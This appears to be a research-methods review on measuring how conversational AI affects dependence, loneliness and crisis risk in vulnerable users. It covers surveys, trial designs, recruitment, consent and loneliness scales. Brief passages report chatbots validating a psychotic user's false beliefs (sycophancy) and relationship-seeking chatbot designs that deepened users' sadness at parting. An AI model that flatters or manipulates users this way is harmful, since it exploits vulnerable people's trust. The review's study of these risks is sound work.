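# Measuring dependence and wellbeing effects of conversational AI in vulnerable people

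## What has to be measured, and why it is difficult

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a system that holds open-ended conversations in text or voice. The term covers general assistants such as ChatGPT and products sold as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. People use both for company and emotional support, and some of these users are lonely, very young, old or mentally ill. Researchers study whether these users come to depend on the chatbot, whether it replaces other people in their lives, and whether it changes their risk of suicide, self-harm or psychosis (a loss of touch with reality).

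Most evidence so far covers short periods. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, mapped 58 studies, reports and policy documents from the decade to January 2026. They found the strongest evidence for therapy chatbots, which deliver a structured treatment and reduced symptoms in the short term in some settings. There was still only emerging evidence that open-ended companion chatbots reduce loneliness for long, and limited evidence on whether they displace human relationships.

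### How common emotional use is

The most detailed UK figures come from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a trial. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI at least once for company, a social chat or emotional support. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, so the odds for a 60-year-old were less than half those for a 20-year-old.

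The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, of the people who reported any emotional use of AI, 68% had turned to a general assistant and only 5% to a product made for companionship, or roughly 22% and under 2% of all UK adults. A study that recruits only from companion apps will therefore miss most emotional use. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, takes a similar view, that the risks come from the underlying technology and its design, however the product is labelled.

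American figures look lower. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. In the same survey, 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those 65 and over. Among American teenagers aged 13 to 17 surveyed by Pew in autumn 2025, 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation.

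Other surveys give different numbers, largely because their questions and respondents differ. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users turn to these systems for personal and emotional support, a category that includes asking for help with decisions. Pew's 10% of all adults is about 20% of chatbot users, so a good part of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. The rest comes from how broadly each survey defines the behaviour. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) finds that 27% of US adult internet users have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, counting those who confide in a chatbot, rehearse difficult situations with it or seek its advice on important life issues. A third of that group thought of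 the chatbot as a friend. Prevalence figures therefore need to be quoted with the question asked and the group surveyed.

### The outcomes, followed through one invented user

Owen, a hypothetical 23-year-old, moves to a new city for night work in a warehouse, and within a month he speaks to almost nobody outside his shift. He is in *social isolation*, which means he has few contacts and little interaction with other people. An observer could establish this by counting his calls and visits. *Loneliness* is the distress of having less or poorer social connection than one wants, and since it is a feeling, a researcher has to ask him about it. Owen might be quite content in his isolation for a while, and a colleague with a spouse and many friends might be lonely.

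After a few weeks he is lonely and starts talking to a general assistant when he gets home, soon for three hours at a time. This is *heavy use*, meaning a large amount of use in time, messages or days, whether or not it does harm. Many heavy users are unlike Owen. Gottfried and colleagues found that 12% of US adults used chatbots several times a day and another 4% almost constantly, and that the most common purposes were searching for information and work.

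Owen then starts telling the chatbot about his money worries and asking it how to answer his manager. *Reliance* means regularly turning to the chatbot for support, company or decisions. It may be harmless, as relying on a sister or a diary usually is. It becomes *dependence* when it comes with impaired control, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, or neglect of other parts of life. Owen means to be asleep by nine in the morning but is still typing at noon. He misses shifts, and he cannot settle to anything when the service goes down.

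Real outages provide some evidence of this. The AI Security Institute studied a Reddit forum for Character.AI users and found that during one outage people posted at more than 30 times the usual hourly rate. Many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness, disrupted sleep or neglected responsibilities. Because these users chose to post, their posts show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are among users in general.

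*Displacement* occurs when chatbot use replaces contact with people that would otherwise have happened. Owen used to talk to his sister for an hour when she rang on Sundays. Now when she rings, he is talking to the chatbot and doesn't answer. If he would have ignored the call anyway, because he was tired or ashamed of how things were going, the chatbot did not displace the conversation. Displacement is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

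A *crisis outcome* is a severe event such as a suicide attempt, a suicide death, hospital-treated self-harm or a psychotic episode. Suppose that in the spring Owen harms himself and needs hospital treatment. There is no good reason to assume that each step in his story led to the next. A person can have a crisis after very little chatbot use, and a dependent user may never have one.

### Who counts as vulnerable

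In this research, a vulnerable user is someone whom a given pattern of chatbot use is more likely to harm, or would harm more severely. Age is one marker. JCOTS argues that minors' developmental needs may make them more susceptible to emotional harm, though it also found documented harm among adults and only limited scientific evidence on minors. Isolated older adults may have nobody close enough to notice a change in them. Pew found that 1% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots for companionship. At that rate, a survey of 2,000 people in this age group would include about 20 such users, so researchers have to recruit such groups deliberately.

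Diagnosis is another marker of vulnerability. Depression drains the energy people need to see others, and talking to a chatbot takes very little. A chatbot may endorse a false belief held by someone developing psychosis. Li and colleagues include such endorsement, which they call maladaptive validation or sycophancy, among the reported and hypothesised risks. For people with suicidal thoughts, one bad reply when they are at high risk could matter more than months of ordinary use.

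Yet a list of diagnoses would have missed Owen, who had none when he moved. He was vulnerable because he was in a new city, with a job that kept him awake while everyone he knew was asleep. Bereavement or divorce could do the same to somebody else, whereas a person with long-standing depression, a good therapist and an attentive family may run less risk than he does. Survey evidence also suggests that circumstances matter. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The characteristic that stood out among those who had none of the kinds of friendship it covered was the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. The link remained substantial after the researchers accounted for country, gender, age and the quality of the relationship with parents. No medical record would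 contain that fact, and it can change within a year, so a study that classifies people as vulnerable or not only at the start will have some of them in the wrong group by the end.

### Two study designs and a unit

A single survey can count users and count lonely people. To learn how one affects the other, researchers mainly use two designs.

A *cohort study* follows the same people over time without controlling what they do. Researchers might ask 5,000 adults every three months for two years about their chatbot use, their loneliness and their contact with others. They could then see whether a participant's loneliness rose before or after their chatbot use did.

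A *randomised trial* assigns people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. In a large enough trial, lonely people, poor people and night workers end up spread about evenly across the groups. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial with their 2,028 adults. Each person talked on weekdays for four weeks to a randomly assigned version of the same chatbot, and the versions differed in how strongly they behaved like someone seeking a relationship. People with the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 percentage points more sadness when conversations ended than people with the cold, formal ones. Because nobody chose their own version, the chatbot's manner explains that gap. But the comparison doesn't show what would have happened to the same people with no chatbot at all.

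Studies use different questionnaires with different scoring, so researchers often express effects in *standard deviations* (SD), the typical spread of scores in a group. Suppose loneliness scores average 40 with an SD of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 30 and 50. A chatbot that raised the average by 2 points would have an effect of 0.2 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. That shift would be hard to notice in one person but could still matter across millions of people.

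### Lonely people seek out chatbots

In the Gallup survey, 33% of the young people used AI as a companion, and those who did were lonelier than those who did not. The researchers did not treat this as evidence of harm, because they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, whether AI changed their social lives, or whether other circumstances accounted for both the loneliness and the AI use.

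Self-selection makes these effects hard to measure, because people decide how much to use a chatbot for reasons related to the outcomes under study. It takes two forms. In *reverse causation*, the supposed effect is actually the cause. For example, Owen opened the chatbot because he was already lonely. In *confounding*, a third factor affects both chatbot use and the outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. For example, night work cut Owen off from his friends and also left him awake at hours when only a chatbot would answer.

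Self-selection alone can produce a large gap in loneliness between chatbot users and non-users. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 40% of the lonely adults use it for company, compared with 10% of the others. That gives 80 lonely users and 80 who are not lonely, so half of all users are lonely. Among the 840 non-users, 120 are lonely, or about 14%. Users are therefore about three and a half times as likely as non-users to be lonely.

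If the chatbot ends the loneliness of 20 of those 80 lonely users, 60 of the 160 users will still be lonely. That is 38%, far above the 14% among non-users, so a survey taken at that point would make a helpful product look harmful.

The bias can also make AI use look protective. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*, a summary of research on teenagers, describes the young people who did not use AI as the most socially isolated group, with raised levels of loneliness, anxiety and sadness. But they also had the lowest socioeconomic status of any group, and poverty can limit both a teenager's access to technology and their chances to see friends.

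Asking people for their opinion does not solve the problem, because they would have to compare life with the chatbot to the same life without it, and nobody has observed both. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 39% of US adults thought chatbots did more to hurt people who used them for loneliness, 19% thought they did more to help, and 27% were unsure. Among adults under 30, the heaviest users for emotional support, 49% thought they did more to hurt. Yet when Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans about themselves, few reported any effect on their own happiness or relationships.

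Following people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but it does not remove confounding. Each may well increase the other, and separating the two effects would then take repeated measurement and strong statistical assumptions.

### Dependence, displacement and crisis need different evidence

Dependence is evident in how a person uses a chatbot and what happens when they try to stop, so neither hours of use nor a question about satisfaction can reveal it. Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. In their trial, participants initially rated relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than colder ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Sadness at parting grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A satisfaction survey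 would have detected only the decline in appeal. Detecting dependence requires repeatedly asking the same people detailed questions about control, distress and neglect, over more than four weeks.

Measuring whether chatbots displace human contact requires a comparison group, because a phone call has been displaced only if it would otherwise have taken place. Gallup found that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, but its researchers noted that they could not tell from this pattern whether AI supplemented or replaced human relationships. The most direct evidence would come from a trial that gives some people a chatbot, or asks some existing users to stop, and then counts calls and meetings with other people in both groups.

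Crisis outcomes are hard to measure because they are rare. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 people need hospital treatment for self-harm in a year. A four-week trial with 1,000 people in each group would average about 0.4 cases per group, or 0.8 in the chatbot group if the chatbot doubled the risk, and no analysis could detect that difference. Researchers also could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that they suspected of making things worse. The evidence therefore has to come from very large populations, through health records, which capture the events themselves, and conversation logs, which OpenAI used to estimate how many users are in apparent crisis each week. But health records seldom mention chatbots, and conversation logs usually don't show what a person did after sending a suicidal message.

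## Defining heavy use and recruiting vulnerable people

To link chatbot use to loneliness, dependence or crisis, researchers need a record of how much each person used a chatbot and for what, which epidemiologists call the *exposure*. Most researchers ask people to report their own use, which is cheap but inaccurate.

### How far self-report errs

The best evidence on the size of the error comes from studies of phones and social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies that both asked people about their use and logged it automatically. The two measures correlated at only 0.38, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. In 49 comparisons of averages, the self-reported average was within 5% of the logged one in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers cannot correct self-reports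 by a standard amount.

Random error of this size makes real associations harder to detect. If logged chatbot use correlates with loneliness at 0.20, and people's reporting errors are unrelated to their loneliness, self-reported use will correlate with loneliness at about 0.38 × 0.20, or 0.076. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the association at a 5% significance level, a study would need about 195 people if it used logs and about 1,360 if it used self-reports.

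In vulnerable groups, errors in self-reported use are probably not random. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites earlier research in which people who were more depressed or lonely made larger errors when estimating their use. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compares phone tracking with self-reports from 495 adolescents. Tracked social media use averaged 1.64 hours, while the adolescents' reports about the past year averaged 1.44 hours. Only the past-year reports correlated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood. The correlation was small, but a study without tracking could have mistaken it for an effect of social media.

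People also misjudge what they use chatbots for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked 52 people which kinds of personal request they made most often, then compared their answers with their ChatGPT or Claude histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind, although some of the mismatch may be because people and the labelling software understood the categories differently. Small uses seem especially easy to overlook. In an experiment for *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when given the task.

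### Donated histories and device records

A *donated history* is a copy of a person's past conversations that they download and give to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 300 people, who obtained them under European data protection law. Each history includes the text and time of every message and the model that answered, so it can document years of use before the study began.

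But a donated chat history covers only one product. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that 76.5% of people who donated ChatGPT histories also used another AI service more than once a month. Donors may also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated chats were more often single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who declined. The paper contradicts itself on whether heavier users were more likely to donate. Its analysis includes a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results. The correction depends on how well the researchers can predict who donates.

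Privacy concerns deter many people from taking part, but software can reduce the data they have to share. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a script on the participant's own computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. The text still passed through Google's Gemini service for labelling, but Cheng and colleagues received only labels, times and totals, which participants could inspect first.

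Device records capture time across several apps but usually not what people wrote. *Longitudinal Patterns of Digital Parenting Restrictions and Adolescent Screen Use* used tracking software that worked only on Android phones, because Apple's system does not allow such tracking. Phone records also miss chatbot use on a laptop. A practical compromise is to question everyone, track as many phones as possible and collect chat histories from a subgroup. Researchers can then use the subgroup to estimate the error in everyone else's answers.

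### What to record

| Item | Working definition | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Time per day with the chatbot open | Device record |
| Messages | Number the person sends per day | Donated history or company log |
| Active days | Days per month with at least one message | Donated history or company log |
| Session length | Time from first to last message, with a new session after a gap of, say, 30 minutes | Donated history or company log |
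| Night use | Share of conversations between 23:00 and 04:59 local time | Donated history, with time zone |
| Purpose | Company, emotional support, advice, information or work | Questions, or labels on messages |
| Product | Every assistant and companion app in the past month | Questions and device record |
| Memory and voice | Whether each is on, and since when | Questions or company log |

These measures can rank the same people differently. *RealCompanion* (2026), which draws on ten people's real conversations, includes one person with 12,627 turns over 95 active days. Another had fewer turns but was active every day for 111 days. Two of the ten supplied 73% of all turns, so an average over turns would mostly describe those two. Researchers should therefore calculate a figure for each person before averaging across people.

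Studies need to define sessions separately from conversations because people return to old conversations. In the chat histories used in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the average conversation spanned 16.6 hours, which almost certainly includes time when people weren't typing.

The time of day is also informative. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, compared 766 donors by their answers to a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 23:00 and 04:59, against 9.7% for the rest. Insomnia or shift work could explain the difference. For Owen, the night worker, it would make more sense to count conversations during the hours when he normally sleeps.

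Purpose belongs on the list because there is evidence that it predicts problems better than amount of use does. Settings matter because they change the product. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes how ChatGPT automatically adds information to its memory of a user when it identifies that information as useful for later. Two people who spend the same number of minutes with ChatGPT may therefore be using rather different chatbots. Voice may also change the experience, and OpenAI has studied heavy voice users separately.

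### Where heavy use begins

A fixed threshold, such as an hour a day, is easy to explain and lets researchers compare studies, but it can leave almost nobody in the heavy group. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a study of young people's devices in which users of generative AI apps averaged 2.37 minutes a day and the median was 0.18 minutes, or 11 seconds. A few heavy users raised the average to about 13 times the median.

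Defining heavy users as the top tenth of a sample guarantees a group large enough to analyse. But in a sample like that one, the top tenth could include children who spent only minutes a day, while among companion-app users it might begin at several hours. The cut-off also rises as everyone's use grows.

Comparing people with their own past use would flag Owen when he went from ten minutes a day to forty, well before he reached an hour. The comparison has to allow for general growth. The number of messages that Cheng and colleagues' participants sent doubled each year, so a rule that flagged anyone whose use had doubled since last year would flag the typical participant. This definition also fails for new users, who have no past use to compare, and for someone who has talked to a chatbot for four hours every day since 2023.

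In most studies, researchers should keep the full range of use in the main analysis. If they need a heavy-use group, they should define it before they see the outcomes, then check whether the result holds under other definitions.

### Who is missing from panels and forums

Many studies recruit from online panels such as Prolific, whose members answer surveys for pay. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 panel members in the US, UK and Canada and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. By comparison, Pew found that only about half of US adults used any chatbot. Such panels therefore over-represent chatbot users and probably miss people who are too ill or disorganised to take paid surveys.

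Panel members may also let a chatbot answer for them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched ChatGPT histories to 712,930 survey submissions and found AI help in only 1% of them. But the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation of extra daily ChatGPT use, so the problem is worst among the heavy users these studies most need to hear from. Over half of the assisted submissions contained AI-supplied answers about personal matters such as attitudes and preferences.

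User forums attract people with strong attachments or grievances and miss those who keep their use private. Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* describes a national survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports that 19.2% of the age group, or about 8.2 million people, had asked for such advice.

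Random selection solves only part of the problem. Pew surveys a panel of randomly selected adults, and one recent survey had 3,488 respondents, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). At Pew's 4% rate of companionship use, a sample of that size contains about 140 companionship users, few of them severely lonely. Unwell people may also decline to take part. *Parental Mental Health, Gender, and Lifestyle Effects*, a survey in northern Italy, found that parents reported worse mental health in adolescents who did not fill in their own questionnaires.

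### Clinics, schools, helplines and apps

Recruiting through clinics gives researchers confirmed diagnoses, records they can follow with permission, and staff who can respond to a crisis. But it misses people who have never sought treatment, including those who talk to a chatbot instead. Schools reach nearly a whole age group, although the pupils most at risk may be absent. Helplines reach people in acute distress, but a caller in danger can't properly consider whether to join a study. It is better to invite callers some days later, if they have agreed to further contact.

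Inviting people inside the app ensures that participants use the product. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed an 11-question pop-up survey to very heavy users and a comparison group, and linked the answers to their accounts. The study therefore did not have to rely on self-reported use. This method requires the company's cooperation and misses people who have stopped using the product.

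Developers still need a short screening questionnaire to recruit depressed users, because current evidence suggests that messages alone don't reliably identify them. In Sehgal, Folk and colleagues' study, the best language model of symptoms found about half of the people with at least moderate depression. Only 34% of those it flagged had such symptoms, not much more than the 25% in the whole sample.

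### Evidence from Israel and Guangzhou

Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 AI users in Israel. Blizovsky (2026), in *In an Israeli survey, 47% of AI users who reported severe distress turned to it for support*, reports that 29.3% of all respondents and 47% of those in severe distress had turned to AI at least once for emotional support or help with coping. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, says the study was published in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. The survey suggests that many people who seek support from AI are distressed. But the 47% covers only distressed people who use AI, so it overstates the share among all distressed people if some of them never use AI. Seeking support at least once is also a much lower threshold than daily use.

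For *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) recruited people aged 60 or over through six community health centres in Guangzhou. They handed out 500 questionnaires and analysed 427. They defined a companionship user as anyone who had talked to a chatbot in the past three months for company or reassurance, or to share everyday experiences or express emotions. By this definition, 168 people (39%) were users.

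Users were less lonely than non-users with similar social ties, health, income and education, scoring 1.2 points lower (about 0.7 SD) on a scale from 3 to 9. The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively few human ties and 0.7 among those with many. Among users, however, loneliness was 0.75 points higher for each extra point on a five-point index of emotional dependence.

In the Gallup survey of young people, by contrast, those who used AI as a companion were lonelier. If lonely older people seek out chatbots, that would raise users' loneliness scores, so it cannot explain why users in Guangzhou scored lower, but other kinds of selection might. The researchers had no measure of earlier loneliness or of why people had started, so a sociable woman whose grandson set up the app for her would make the chatbot look beneficial even if it had no effect. The dependence index was also new and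 not fully validated.

The 39% figure is also not an estimate of how many older people use chatbots for company, because the researchers chose the centres partly for convenience and used a broad definition. Pew's figure for Americans aged 65 and over was 1%. Recruiting at health centres and community activities also tends to miss people who cannot leave home, who may be the loneliest.

### How many people to screen

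Suppose researchers want to recruit 400 people who use a chatbot daily for emotional support. Kirk and colleagues found that 4% of UK adults did so. If half of those eligible consent, the researchers would need to screen 400 ÷ (0.04 × 0.5), or 20,000 adults. If participants must also be severely lonely, and a tenth of daily users are, they would need to screen 200,000.

Fewer than half of eligible people may finish a study that asks for their private conversations. Of the 932 people who started Cheng and colleagues' screening survey, 139 were eligible and 52 of those (37%) finished. At that rate, the first study would have to screen about 27,000 people.

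Recruiting where lonely people are common reduces the number of people who must be screened. If 8% of the clients of a group of bereavement services used a chatbot daily for support, and half of those users were severely lonely, screening 20,000 clients would again be enough if 50% consented. The results would apply to bereaved people, but perhaps not to lonely students.

*Oversampling* lets researchers recruit enough people from a small group and still estimate figures for the whole population. They enrol a larger proportion of participants from the group than its share of the population, then weight each answer by the number of people that participant represents. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 500 are severely lonely. Researchers enrol 300 people at random from the lonely group and 300 from the rest, and find that 30% of the lonely participants and 10% of the others use a chatbot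 daily. The raw average is 20%, but each lonely participant represents about 1.7 people and each of the others about 31.7, so the weighted estimate for the town is 11%.

Because the weights are unequal, estimates about the whole town from these 600 people are about as precise as estimates from 330 people chosen at random. Weighting also requires knowing each person's chance of selection. Nobody knows the chance that a given lonely person posts on a Reddit forum, so weighting can't make a sample of forum users representative of all users.

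### Consent, minors and impaired capacity

Participants should be able to agree to a questionnaire while refusing to share their chats, phone data or health records. Chats often contain other people's secrets, which is a reason to remove names before upload. Researchers need to tell participants whether anybody will read their messages soon enough to act on a suicidal one, because someone who wrongly believes a clinician is watching may not call for help.

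Researchers who study minors usually get permission from a parent and agreement from the child. University of Washington's *Study* reports that 640 adolescents and their parents consented to tracking software for a study of phone use at school. Consent is a harder question when researchers study what young people write. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young people aged 1 to 17 typed into chatbots, using an app that guardians install to monitor their children and an optional keyboard that records typing. A guardian installing such an app does not mean that a 15-year-old agreed to let researchers study private messages.

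Requiring parental permission can also distort the sample, because most young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots have told nobody. A permission form for a study of "teenagers who use AI for emotional support" would reveal their chatbot use to their parents. Researchers can instead invite a whole school year to a study of technology and wellbeing, and ask about chatbots in private. They should explain beforehand that they will keep the answers from parents unless someone is in danger. Some ethics committees let older adolescents take part without parental permission when asking for it would put them at risk.

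Adults with dementia, psychosis or severe depression may be unable to consent, but a diagnosis alone does not show whether they can. The researcher can ask the person to explain in their own words what the study involves, what could go wrong and how to leave. Chen and colleagues admitted only people who could consent and answer for themselves. Assistants read the questions aloud where necessary, but relatives could not answer for participants. This rule protects the accuracy of loneliness scores, because relatives cannot reliably report another person's feelings, but it excludes many people with dementia.

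Where the law allows, a representative can consent for someone who lacks capacity, but researchers should still respect that person's own refusal. Capacity can also change during a long study. Someone who joins while well may become psychotic six months later, when the data matter most and the person is most likely to drop out. Researchers should ask participants at the start what they would want to happen if they lost capacity, and check capacity again at each contact.

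## Choosing scales for loneliness and wellbeing

Researchers studying whether chatbots ease or worsen loneliness must choose how to measure it. *Single-item versus scale*, a Canadian comparison, cites reviews that found more than 60 loneliness scales, with no agreement on which is best or what score indicates that a person is lonely.

Scales can be compared on *reliability*, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. It runs from 0 to 1. Researchers estimate it from how strongly a scale's items correlate (internal consistency), or from how closely people's scores match when they answer again a few weeks later (test-retest).

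The table covers the main loneliness scales and four others: the Lubben scale for social isolation, the WHO-5 (World Health Organization index) for wellbeing, the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) for depression, and the GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) for anxiety. Most of the loneliness figures come from *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022), which drew on 2,318 reports. The figures for the shorter UCLA forms come from *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale*, and the UCLA averages come from *A Systematic Review of the Development and Psychometric Properties of Loneliness Measures*.

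| Scale | Content | Recall period | Score | Reliability | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 20 items | How often the person feels left out, understood, close to others or short of company | None set | 20–80 | 0.87 internal, 0.83 test-retest | Mean 36–37, SD 10–11, in US students in 1980 |
| UCLA, 8 items | A selection from the 20 | None set | 8–32 | 0.84 | Mean 17–18, SD 4, in Zimbabwean teenagers |
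| UCLA, 3 items | Lacking companionship, feeling left out, feeling isolated | None set | 3–9 | 0.72–0.87 | 6 or more often counts as lonely |
| De Jong Gierveld, 11 or 6 items | Emptiness, rejection and missing people; having enough people to trust and lean on | None set | 0–11 or 0–6 | 0.84 | 3 or more (of 11) or 2 or more (of 6) counts as lonely |
| Single direct question | How often or how strongly the person feels lonely | Varies | Varies | About 0.5 to over 0.7 | Depend on wording |
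| Lubben, 6 items | How many relatives and friends the person hears from, confides in and could ask for help | Past month for contact | 0–30 | About 0.8 | Under 12 suggests isolation |
| WHO-5 | How often the person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested | Two weeks | 0–100, higher is better | Over 0.8 | Mean 60–70 in European surveys; 50 or less suggests checking for depression |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression | Two weeks | 0–27 | 0.86–0.89 | Mean about 3 in Germany; 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression |
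| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety | Two weeks | 0–21 | About 0.9 | Mean about 3 in Germany; 10 or more suggests at least moderate anxiety |

### Differences between the loneliness scales

About 64% of the loneliness studies in Maes and colleagues' database used some form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The short forms save time but can be much less reliable. Among Zimbabwean girls with an average age of about 17, reliability was 0.72 for the 20-item form, 0.60 for an 8-item form and only 0.38 for a 4-item form. The 3-item form is usually more reliable than that, although *The effect of loneliness on depressive symptoms in the 65+ European population* reported a reliability of only 0.69.

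The 8-item form also partly reflects personality. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (Mund, Maes and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a study of 608 couples, scores on the 8-item form correlated at −0.30 with sociability, compared with −0.05 for the 3-item form. Two different 8-item versions are in use, so researchers have to state which one they used.

The De Jong Gierveld scale separates *emotional loneliness*, the lack of a close attachment, from *social loneliness*, the lack of a wider circle. The distinction is useful because a chatbot might provide something like closeness without adding anyone to a person's circle. But all the emotional items are negatively worded and all the social ones positively worded, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will look emotionally lonely and socially well supported. Maes and colleagues also judged some items to be in the wrong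 group, such as one in the emotional group about missing having people around.

### Asking directly, and stigma

Most of these scales avoid the word "lonely" because many people are embarrassed to apply it to themselves. Mund and colleagues cite earlier studies in which men reported less loneliness than women when asked directly, but as much or more when asked indirectly. In their own study, agreement between people's self-ratings and their partners' ratings of them was 0.55 on the 8-item UCLA scale but only 0.22 on the statement "I feel lonely".

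Indirect questions, by contrast, can measure something other than loneliness. Maes and colleagues concluded that two of the 20 UCLA items, including one about being an outgoing person, do not measure loneliness at all. A direct question does ask about loneliness, and it may be more reliable than commonly thought. Mund and colleagues tested three single questions on 411 people, three times at two-week intervals, and estimated a reliability above 0.70 for each, compared with earlier estimates of 0.46 to 0.60.

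The two kinds of question often identify different people as lonely, so a study should include both and name its main measure in advance. *Measuring Older Adult Loneliness Across Countries* (Newmyer, Verdery and colleagues, 2022) found that correlations between loneliness measures within the same national ageing study ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. Researchers who chose their main measure after seeing the results could therefore often find one that gave the result they wanted.

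### Whether a score means the same for a teenager and a widower

A widower whose children visit every day may say he often lacks companionship because he misses his wife. A teenager who gives the same answer may have nobody to sit with at lunch. If equally lonely people in different groups give systematically different answers, the groups' average scores are not comparable. A scale has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way across groups or over time. The weaker form, metric invariance, means that a given increase in loneliness changes answers by the same amount in each group, which is enough to compare correlations. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means that equally lonely people in different groups also give the same answers on average.

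The evidence favours the shorter scales for samples of mixed ages. Maes and colleagues report that short UCLA forms showed scalar invariance across age in German, American and British adults, while the 20-item form showed only partial scalar invariance in the British study. The 6-item De Jong Gierveld scale showed scalar invariance across age in a Dutch sample aged from adolescence to old age. In Spanish adults, however, the De Jong Gierveld scale was not invariant across marital status or living arrangements, so comparing widowers with married men may mislead even when they are the same age.

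Long studies also need a scale that is invariant over time. When Canadian adults answered the 20-item UCLA scale twice, two weeks apart, the scale did not show even metric invariance. The 6-item De Jong Gierveld scale was scalar invariant over nine years in the Netherlands, which makes it the better choice for following chatbot users.

### Isolation and mood

The Lubben scale measures the size of a person's social network, so it can detect a change that loneliness scales miss. Suppose Owen, the night worker, has felt less lonely since he began talking to the chatbot, but the number of friends he hears from each month has fallen from four to one. A loneliness scale would show the improvement but not the loss of contact.

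Studies need to measure mood separately because loneliness and depression overlap. In Mund and colleagues' study of couples, loneliness correlated with depressiveness at 0.55 to 0.60 on most of the scales. If both fall by a similar amount, the chatbot may have improved mood in general. Answers to some mood questions also depend on circumstances. The PHQ-9 covers poor sleep and tiredness, and the WHO-5 covers waking up rested, so Owen's night shifts would worsen both scores even if he were content.

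The ninth PHQ question covers thoughts of death or self-harm. It cannot replace a suicide-risk instrument, and researchers should include it only if somebody will read the answers promptly. Otherwise the PHQ-8, which leaves it out, is a better choice.

### Relief for an evening, and loneliness that lasts

The same question can measure *momentary loneliness* (how lonely a person feels now) or *lasting loneliness* (how lonely they generally are), depending on the period it covers. The UK Government's *research on the measurement of loneliness* uses "chronic" only for loneliness that persists over an extended period.

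De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured momentary loneliness in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They used the three UCLA items but asked people how they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale. One experiment compared different 15-minute activities, including talking to Jessie, a friendly chatbot they had built. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another participant. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each, and the human partner was a stranger, so this does not show that a chatbot reduces loneliness as much as a friend would.

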